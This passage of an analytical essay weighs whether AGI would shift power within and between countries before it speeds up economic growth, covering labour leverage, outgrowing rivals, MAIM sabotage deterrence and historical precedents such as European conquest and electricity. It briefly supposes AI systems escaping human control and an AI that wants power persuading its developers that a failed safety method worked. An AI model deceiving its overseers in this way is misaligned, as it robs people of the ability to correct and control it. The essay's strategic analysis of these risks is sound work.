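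Share ownership also depends on the government that enforces it. Most property today exists as an entry in a register, which owners trust because courts and police back it. Someone whose work nobody needs, and who could not resist if the government cancelled the entry, would keep their shares only as long as those in power allowed it.

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that people will continue to earn wages. He was responding to Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*. He notes that machines now do almost everything workers did in 1800, but workers still receive at least half of national income. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. A surgeon will still hire a secretary who types more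 slowly than she does, because every hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. Tabarrok expects even very capable AI to face similar trade-offs.

The surgeon can't copy herself to do the typing, but an AI worker's owner may be able to copy the AI. If so, Restrepo's ceiling on wages applies to the typist. Commenters under Tabarrok's essay added that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not enough pay to buy food. Others replied that people would own the AI and spend the proceeds on things made by humans, so this defence of wages partly depends on people keeping their property.

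Workers' leverage comes from the damage they can do by stopping work, so good wages alone would not give it to them. Suppose people earn 3 per cent of national income doing things that machines could do just as well. A general strike would reduce the country's output by about 3 per cent, which is a mild recession. A complete strike today would stop hospitals, power stations and food deliveries within days. People would keep real leverage only in jobs that machines couldn't take over quickly, which would exclude baristas even if customers preferred them to machines.

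Wide access to AI is probably the most direct answer to the fear of concentrated power. *All Watched Over*, a 2026 blog post by someone who works on AI safety, recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who saw computers as tools of large companies and the military and helped turn them into personal machines. The post concedes that the best AI is getting larger and more expensive, and that concentration could be the "default path", but argues that people can still choose to prevent a monopoly on intelligence through checks and balances like those that have constrained American presidents.

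Access to the same model would not make people equally powerful, because someone with a million chips can run far more copies than someone with one. It could still help citizens to audit a budget, check an official claim or organise a campaign. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes giving people leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labour. If every citizen controlled a share of the country's computing power and could refuse to let anyone use it, that would restore something like the right to strike, provided the government couldn't take the shares back.

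### How much growth these arguments need

Only some versions of the worry depend on explosive growth. In the version Transformer describes, growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year puts people out of work faster than they can find new jobs. Tax revenue from employment collapses just as more people need support, and disoriented voters turn against democracy. If growth stayed at 3 per cent because firms were slow to adopt AI, most of this would not happen, or would happen slowly enough for governments to respond.

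Drago and Laine expect robotics to hold back explosive growth. Their argument requires only that machines earn most of a country's income, which could happen even if the economy were hardly growing. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires AI to spread through most of society, but not at any particular speed. Both arguments would fail if the bottlenecks were jobs that only people could do.

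Fast growth might make ordinary people richer even as their share of income falls. If that share fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent while output rose tenfold, their income would rise from 60 units to 100. The condition θ > μ leaves out this gain because it compares only shares. People with a comfortable flat and free medical care may be less willing to risk them in a revolt. Their loss of power would then be more peaceful but no smaller.

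Coups and repression depend least on economic growth, because they require only that machines can replace soldiers, police and officials. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than 1 per cent of the country's labour force. Machines could replace them all without much effect on GDP, and someone planning a coup would need only a fraction of that number in the right places. The timing depends on robots. If robots are ready for armies before they are ready for hospitals and building sites, the political change could come years before the economic one. If commanders find that they can't trust robots with weapons, they will still need human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

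## Power between states: a decisive lead or gradual catch-up

A country facing a stronger neighbour relies on its own weapons, its allies and the trade that the neighbour would lose by attacking. AGI could weaken all three if one country got it well before the others. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, in which an actor's lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

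A country could gain such a lead in two ways. It could use AI to develop weapons or hacking tools that nobody can resist, perhaps before its economy had grown noticeably, so the political change would come first. Or its economy could grow so much faster than everyone else's that it ended up with nearly all the world's output, and the political change would be a result of that growth.

### Outgrowing everyone else

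Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output, about the American share today, grows by 20 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 25/75, or 1/3. When it has 90 per cent of world output, the ratio is 90/10, or 9, which is 27 times as large. The ratio rises by a factor of 1.20/1.03 each year, so the number of years, n, satisfies

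(1.20/1.03)^n = 27

It takes about 22 years, or about 14 if the leader grows at 30 per cent. The leader passes half of world output much earlier, after about seven years in the slower case and five in the faster one.

But 14 years is a long time to stay ahead in technology. If the others get the same technology after a delay and then grow as fast as the leader, its share stops rising:

| Delay before the others match the leader's growth | Leader's final share at 20% growth | Leader's final share at 30% growth |
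|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 26% |
| 1 year | 28% | 30% |
| 5 years | 42% | 52% |
| 10 years | 61% | 77% |

A lead of a few months therefore changes almost nothing, even with explosive growth.

This changes if growth keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes AGI with robots and gives each country's output as

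Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this formula, larger economies grow faster. Take two countries with the same technology and no trade between them, one with an output of 2 and the other with an output of 1, and set k at 0.05. The larger starts by growing at 10 per cent a year and the smaller at 5 per cent. After eight years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller, and after nine years it is 11 times the size. (In the tenth year the formula gives it infinite output, so nobody should take the last few steps literally.) A country could pull away in this model just by being bigger, without having better AI than anyone else.

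Trade makes that harder, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States stayed at 25 per cent of world output, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Forethought thinks the United States might also reach it alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent, which is roughly the result if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold.

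The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A government might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year, because output would recover in less than two years.

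Another reason for a bloc to be cautious is that some of its members could later outgrow the rest. If 51 out of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead, because they could catch up once it had discovered most of the technology that is possible. But it could make its lead permanent if it claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead. These far exceed the resources on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy.

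Forethought also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about 400 trillion dollars. If a company acquired a trillion dollars' worth of robots and factories and then kept its monopoly on the best AI for nine months, it would have to double its equipment every month to overtake everyone else in that time. Forethought estimates that each doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, so overtaking everyone else would take nearly nine years. According to a later note, more advanced AI might speed this up considerably.

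### Factories that build factories

The doubling time of machinery matters for countries too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an industrial explosion, in which robots and AI expand industry without human workers. A power station or high-tech factory now takes about one to three years to build, not counting permits, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. In their example, a group of automated factories can build the same number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of the factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles about every two and a half.

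Robots might multiply faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a robot costs 100,000 dollars and works five times the hours of an employee who earns 50,000 dollars a year. It would do 250,000 dollars' worth of work a year and cost about 25,000 dollars a year to run, so it would pay for itself in less than six months. This estimate holds only while robots are scarce, because large numbers of them would lower the price of the work they do.

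MacAskill and Moorhouse think an industrial explosion could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. Authoritarian governments may be able to sustain higher savings rates and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. If a dictatorship used 75 per cent of its factories to build more factories, while a democracy used only 40 per cent because its voters wanted to consume more, the dictatorship's industry would double in size relative to the democracy's about every six years.

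But saving more doesn't guarantee faster growth. Investors in a dictatorship have more reason to fear that the ruler will take what they build, and a ruler who directs the investment personally may choose badly. If one country waived its planning rules to grow as fast as it could, democracies might also feel forced to do the same, and the local opposition that now stops some American data centres would carry less weight. Foreign competition would then weaken people's influence at home even in a country that kept up.

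### Theft, copying and open models

Forethought's main doubt about whether a leading country could outgrow the others is that it might not be able to keep its technology to itself. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly why China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods. A country can train its own model on a foreign model's answers, steal that model's files, or buy a foreign robot and take it apart.

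Sometimes an announcement is enough to help rivals catch up. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it showed how performance improved as the model used more computing power. According to Forethought, that alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own such model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. R1 was an open model, so anyone could download and run it.

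According to the table above, a four-month lead would be almost worthless. But it would matter much more if progress sped up. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and development. If that made research ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old speed. Companies may also use their best systems internally before releasing them, so the real gap can be larger than the gap between released models.

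Even with the same model, a country with few chips can't run many copies. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) helps explain why governments might care more about the chips. It argues that an asset is less strategic if its benefits spread easily to rivals, as those of basic medical research do. Aircraft engines are more strategic because they are so hard to make. When the paper was written, China's defence firms still lagged behind the best engine makers despite government support. By this test, advanced chips look more strategic than ideas for training models, because the ideas spread more easily. Ding and Dafoe also list chips among the assets that depend on a few suppliers, which an enemy might be able to cut off.

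A government that wanted to keep AGI to itself would have to restrain its own companies. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so Forethought expects American AI systems to direct workers in, for example, German factories. Those factories would build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If the US government banned this trade, it would lower American GDP and perhaps shift the business to Chinese companies. Forethought thinks the group most likely to restrict the trade anyway is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. It also mentions a small group that has seized power in the United States. In both cases, economic dominance would require a political decision first.

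### Weapons before growth

A military lead might not have to last nearly as long. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect AI chips to become a basis of national power, because a country with enough of them could have a large workforce without a large population. But they worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because its owner could invent new weapons faster than anyone else.

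They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its rivals even though their nuclear deterrent still worked. One way to get it would be a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", the country could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every enemy submarine or by shooting down whatever missiles the enemy had left.

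Cyberweapons are the most plausible way to gain power before output moves, because they are software and need no new factories. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked American senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. He told them that AGI poses five problems for national security:

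- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond in kind
- a wider shift in what makes armies strong, for example in whether precise weapons beat large numbers of cheap ones
- amateurs who learn from AI how to make dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act independently and may escape human control
- a race to build AGI that makes war more likely

None of these requires faster economic growth, and together they make a good case that AGI could disrupt security early. The case for a decisive lead is weaker, since only the first clearly gives one country a sudden advantage. On the second, Mitre says that adopting a new technology well has mattered more in military history than inventing it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the contest as a long effort to spread AI into wide use rather than a race to reach a finish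 line first.

Most weapons other than software also take time to build. About six and a half years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if all progress had been ten times faster, the gap would have been around 200 days. But AI speeds up design more easily than construction. A missile shield or an ocean-wide sensor network would need new factories. While the leader was building them, its rivals could copy the technology, hide their own weapons or attack.

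Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to complete domination. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver its bombs by other means. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of 300 warheads would leave three, which could destroy three cities.

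Fearon concludes that even a country that outgrew the world, with a massive lead in wealth and conventional forces, could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed governments would hesitate to use theirs over a hacked bank or a trade embargo. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a good reason to doubt that one country could dominate the world completely, but a much weaker reason to doubt dominance that stops short of provoking nuclear war.

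It may not even prevent a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that what leaders believe matters as much as what AI can do. If a government thinks its rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it may attack first, even if the fear is mistaken. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a conflict to start, because it is central to the production of AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

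### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that might give its owner a strategic monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think countries are already close to this situation, and that governments should make it more stable.

A government would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then sabotage it secretly, for instance by having insiders tamper with the training data so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival would struggle to protect itself, because building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies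 could still get in.

To keep this from becoming an ordinary war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. It also recommends agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences.

Critics have attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas AI improves gradually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) stresses that rivals must be able to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side needs enough ability to see and sabotage the other's projects.

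In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that fully automated AI research would be a usable red line. They also argued that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. David Abecassis had objected that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections say this would take months to years.

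A more basic objection concerns incentives. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Let V be the value of winning the race, p the chance that sabotage succeeds, and C the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily. Racing pays when

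(1 − p)V > pC

If C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If C is a twentieth of V, sabotage must have more than about a 95 per cent chance of success to deter a state from racing. In a nuclear exchange, C is the destruction of the country, so a much smaller chance of it is enough to deter a state.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on deterrence alone, because sabotage also disables the project, even if the victim can't tell who was responsible. They add that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its rivals could keep raising the cost. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but it is less reassuring about stability, since the surest way to raise C is to threaten a wider war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if data centres became very resistant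 to hackers and secret sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence, which would be dangerous with or without their proposal. That seems right for the complaints about poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs. But other policies might make attacks less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. If a state can survive being second, V is smaller for the leader and the follower has less reason to strike.

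Sabotage would also affect growth. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that a standoff would postpone superintelligence without disrupting ordinary AI services. But civilian and military AI can run on the same chips, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the 2025 collection that the two are often impossible to tell apart. If rivals treated every large data centre as a possible weapon, the threat of foreign sabotage might limit the number of copied workers more than investors' budgets would.

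### Would the stronger side still trade?

Some people doubt that a decisive lead would lead to conquest. Very strong countries already mostly trade with their weak neighbors. The United States could defeat Mexico's army, but Mexico's wealth comes mainly from the work of its people. A war would kill some of them and make the rest uncooperative, and a long occupation would cost more than it brought in. These skeptics argue that since trade is so much better than war today, it should stay better however wide the gap in power becomes.

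Others reply that this depends on people being the most valuable thing in the conquered country. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, 65 from labour and 35 from land, minerals and machines. An invader that can seize the property but can't make people work gains at most 35. If AGI cuts labour's share to 5, the invader can take the other 95 and run everything with its own AI workers. Seizing a mine is much easier than making a population work, and the invader no longer loses a useful trading partner by driving that population away.

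This reply shows that people would lose some of the protection their usefulness gives them, but not that conquest would be worthwhile. Defenders could easily destroy data centres and power stations, or erase the AI models, before the invader arrived. In some cases, nuclear weapons would make invasion far too dangerous. A country that could double its industry every two and a half years might also find it cheaper to build what it wanted than to fight for it, at least until land or minerals ran short.

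The incentive to conquer would therefore be strongest where AI had made labour cheap, natural resources were still scarce and the victim had no nuclear weapons. A small country rich in copper would have more to fear than China or Russia. Its neighbours might be able to get the copper without invading. If they did not need its workers or manufactured exports, they could threaten to cut off its access to AI unless it sold them the copper on their terms.

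## What earlier technologies changed first

AI could change who holds power before it speeds up economic growth, because the two changes may need different abilities and take different amounts of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He wanted to know when people would lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which he calls the point of no return. He thought this point might pass before AI accelerated world output, the effect other researchers often used to date AI's arrival.

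### Advising a faction is cheaper than automating an economy

Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after its own delay and possibly through different abilities. Kokotajlo sees no reason to assume that the two would happen at the same time, and says that anyone who thinks they would has to explain why.

He expects control to shift first partly because of cost. New AI abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems that get cheaper later. AI can speed up the whole economy only if it does many people's jobs for less than they earn. A political faction, however, might need just one brilliant adviser and could pay a million dollars a day to run it. In one of his scenarios, the first human-level AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. That is at least a hundred times the cost of the software engineer in Epoch AI's comparison, so hardly any company would use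 it. A government could still run one copy day and night for about $88 million a year.

Growth may also take longer. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories, and compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. Wars are often quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in about two years. Kokotajlo suspects that politics moves even faster. He later added AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until AI was powerful enough to get around the rules.

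An AI system that wanted power might get it without conquest. If its developers' safety method had failed, the system would only need to convince the people in charge that the method had worked, and Kokotajlo expects many respected people to be saying so already. He also describes ways to pass the point of no return even if no AI has aims of its own. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems off the market, so that AI changed the balance of power between them while economic growth stayed normal. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe.

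A list of scenarios like this is weak evidence about which change comes first. Someone could write an equally long list in which AI can run an accounts department ten years before it is useful to a general. The different delays are a reason to expect the two changes at different times, but not in a particular order. Kokotajlo concedes much of this, calling his arguments inconclusive and saying that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years later. In a later review of the essay, he nonetheless wrote that the point of no return would probably come first.

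Kokotajlo's point of no return also differs from political change in general. A president who used obedient AI to abolish elections would transform politics, but people might still be able to reduce the risk from AI afterwards. And AI systems could escape human control while parliaments kept meeting as usual. So even if he is right about the timing, his argument covers only some of the ways AGI could affect power.

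### Would output give a warning?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects output to accelerate visibly before the point of no return. In 2018 he defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is a little misleading, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. He reasons that somewhat weaker systems will come before the most powerful ones and will already be useful enough to raise output a great deal.

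Kokotajlo reports that he discussed his essay with Christiano, who was not persuaded. Christiano expected companies to turn AI into products much faster than they had earlier technologies, fast enough to speed up the economy before much better versions of AI appeared.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows when the four-year doubling would come first. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and hold human output at 100. The result depends on how fast AI output grows:

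| Time | Total output if AI output triples each year | Total output if AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI output equals human output | 101 | 100 |
| 3 years before | 104 | 100 |
| 2 years before | 111 | 101 |
| 1 year before | 133 | 110 |
| AI output equals human output | 200 | 200 |
| 1 year after | 400 | 1,100 |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would take it past double. Total output doubles within a single year only after that. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output barely grows for three years and then nearly doubles in the fourth. So Christiano's slow takeoff requires AI output to at most roughly triple each year. The number of Cunningham's AI workers doubles each year, which would be well within that limit.

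Even with the slower growth, power could shift before anyone noticed a boom. Four years before AI output equals human output, AI adds less than one percentage point to yearly growth but already does 1.2 per cent as much work as people do. In the United States, that would be enough labour to replace the armed forces, if suitable robots were available.

The arithmetic also assumes that people are free to use whatever AI can produce. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, mentions the view that governments will keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine unless AI is politically revolutionary. If they do, very capable AI could exist for years without making everybody rich. The post suggests looking for measures other than GDP, noting that GDP did not show computers replacing typists.

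World output has usually followed Christiano's pattern, with a slower doubling before a faster one. Kokotajlo looked for exceptions and found a possible one around 9000 BC, when farming began and output may have doubled after not doubling in the previous 24,000 years. Nobody has good records from that period, so we can learn little from it about how abruptly growth could change.

### European conquest before the Industrial Revolution

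Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the expansion of Europe. By 1700, he writes, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and had forts and ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks it was already fairly clear that Europeans would come to dominate the world. Yet on the estimates he uses, world output in 1700 still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

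Christiano compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. If the analogy held, conquests of this kind would happen during that time, before world growth noticeably accelerated.

The first difficulty is that growth may have begun to accelerate earlier than Kokotajlo thought. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gave population figures, which are a rough guide to output in societies where most people lived near subsistence. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 per cent between 1700 and 1820. World population growth also doubled after 1500, from 0.09 to 0.18 per cent a year.

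Kokotajlo replied, citing estimates of world output, that an observer might first have noticed a new era of growth in 1700. He maintained that the point of no return had already passed by then. But he accepted that the case was weaker evidence than he had thought for a large gap between the shift in control and the acceleration of growth. He also agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would speed up there first.

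The commenter imagined the same history at modern speed. American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and nobody says that a new era has begun until the end of those seven years. Growth would have been unusual for years by then, but economists could have explained it as a recovery from a recession or a pandemic. A government would find this almost as hard to respond to in time as a takeover with no economic warning, though it is less dramatic.

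The second difficulty is that technology only partly explains why Europeans won. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor. The historian Alfred Crosby made disease central to his explanation of European expansion. Matthew Restall, a historian of the Spanish conquest, stresses how heavily the invaders depended on local allies. Cortés had perhaps a thousand Spaniards at the siege of the capital and fought alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs.

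AGI has no obvious equivalent of smallpox, unless someone used it to make a biological weapon. Cortés's alliances are a better parallel. He needed enough of an advantage to make other people want to join him, and their soldiers then did most of the fighting. A country or company with a modest lead in AI might similarly gain power by offering its systems to one side in a conflict between others. It could then start with much less than a decisive strategic advantage.

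Europeans also controlled less of the world in 1700 than Kokotajlo suggests. In the East Indies, the Dutch held some ports and islands while a Javanese kingdom ruled most of Java. The Mughal emperor ruled most of India, and when the English East India Company went to war with him in 1686, it lost and had to ask for a pardon and pay a fine. A Chinese commander drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans of this period had no general military superiority over the large Asian and African powers, and often had to defer to them.

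Much of the conquest came later, when industry was already transforming European economies. According to the historian Daniel Headrick, Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and more than 84 per cent in 1914. Kokotajlo's claim that most of the conquering happened before growth accelerated is therefore doubtful for the world as a whole. It reasonably describes Mexico and Peru, where power changed hands within a few years and the people who lost it never regained it.

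Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy and wrote that other cases might fit better. He was also unsure what the historical equivalent of an AI system with the wrong aims would be, though he wondered whether it might be companies becoming more powerful than governments. The conquest of the Americas shows that political upheaval can come before an economic boom, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens, because he chose it as an example of upheaval coming first.

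### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons changed strategy far more than they changed economic output. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about 2 billion dollars, when the country's annual output was around 200 billion dollars. Within a few years of the project ending, governments had to plan around the bomb. Nuclear power has been useful but has not transformed the economy, and it now supplies around a tenth of the world's electricity.

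*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the difference to how many uses a technology has. Fission has only a few military uses, although its effects on strategy were varied and hard to predict. A country can also maintain a nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry, so nuclear weapons didn't depend on the technology spreading through the economy.

The atomic bomb is a good precedent for a technology changing politics early, but not for one letting a single country take over the world. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, yet it could not stop the Soviets from installing communist governments across much of Eastern Europe in that time. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another great war. An AI weapon might be more useful for making threats if its owner could use it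 without killing anyone, because the threats would be more believable.

### Railways, mass armies and the vote

Railways affected output and armies at about the same time. They made coal and grain cheaper to move, and let governments send hundreds of thousands of men to a border and keep them fed. The political scientists Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage credit railways with making the mass armies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries possible. Ding and Dafoe partly credit Prussia's efficient telegraph service for its rapid mobilisation and victory over France in 1870.

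Some scholars link these armies to the spread of the vote. A government that needs millions of willing soldiers has a reason to give them a say. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise also relies on this kind of leverage. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

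There are also many exceptions. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before it had much of a railway network. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. New Zealand's women got the vote in 1893 without a mass war, while French women did not get it until 1944, despite the First World War. Military need may have helped some groups win the vote, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

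These exceptions change what we should expect from robot soldiers. If conscription had been the main reason for democracy, replacing soldiers with machines would remove democracy's foundation. But people also won the vote in other ways, so they might keep it for other reasons, though they would still lose one means of defending it.

### Electricity in factories and fleets

Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology that was slow to raise productivity. Industrial dynamos, which generate electric current, appeared in the 1870s. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The large rise in productivity came only in the 1920s, about forty years after the main inventions.

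The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. In older factories, one large steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. This change often meant redesigning the factory. It also depended on other inventions, such as the steam turbine, which allowed power stations to supply electricity cheaply.

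Adopting a new technology can even lower growth for a while. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that costly restructuring may at first reduce output and employment. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point because it is another reason political effects might come before growth. But it is equally a reason to expect slow political effects if armies and ministries also have to reorganise before they can use AI well.

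Ding and Dafoe tested whether armies had such delays. They chose electricity because nearly everyone agrees it is a general-purpose technology and people often compare AI to it. They predicted that electricity would take decades to affect warfare, and would do so through many separate uses and greater industrial production.

The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but it took until 1914 for about half of its battle fleet to have a system that aimed and fired all of a ship's heavy guns together. British ships had radio by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The American navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Radio let officials on land give orders to captains who had been their own masters at sea.

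Experts at the time mostly expected something else. In the 1880s and 1890s, writers predicted electric rays and machines that would kill whole armies. The American naval officer Bradley Fiske, who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". But in the First World War, the British used radio to track German submarines and intercept German messages. People who now forecast a single AI "wonder weapon" could be making the same mistake as the writers who predicted electric rays, or missing an application as important as radio.

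Electricity also helped armies through factories, and its largest military effects depended on these economic ones. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was making 30,000 a year by its end. Mass production mattered even more in the Second World War, when American industry built over 250,000 planes.

The British navy had radio and centrally aimed guns a decade before electricity transformed productivity in American factories, so an important military change did come first. But both changes took roughly forty years, and people living through them would have noticed the military and the economy changing gradually, without a sudden shock from one to the other.

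### Why Russia fell behind

Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies favour armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry, even though weaker countries could in principle catch up by buying the technologies from private companies, which sell to anyone. They compared Britain with Russia, whose production of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

The Russian military was eager to use electricity. It trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. It was good at electric mines, and in 1904 it jammed Japanese radio signals, the first use of electronic warfare. But Russia had few skilled electricians and bought important components from abroad. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. Russian troops sent messages that the Germans could read,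 and the Germans took about 100,000 Russian prisoners.

Russia was poor and its army had other weaknesses that could have explained its lag in electricity, so Ding and Dafoe compared electricity with the submarine, which appeared at about the same time and was at least as disruptive, but had few uses outside war. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, and its best ones matched foreign designs. If poverty or bad organisation had caused the electrical gap, they reasoned, Russia should have fallen just as far behind in submarines.

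The comparison is clever but confounded, because Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines and so suffered from the same industrial weakness when the war cut off the supply. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case can support only limited conclusions, that AI differs from nineteenth-century technologies, and that military competition has changed since then.

They still used electricity's timeline to suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the advances in deep learning in the early 2010s. They acknowledged that adoption may be getting faster. The estimate dates from 2021 and assumes that armies have to learn to use AI, so it is a poor guide to AGI that could do much of the learning for them.

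### Inventing a technology and spreading it

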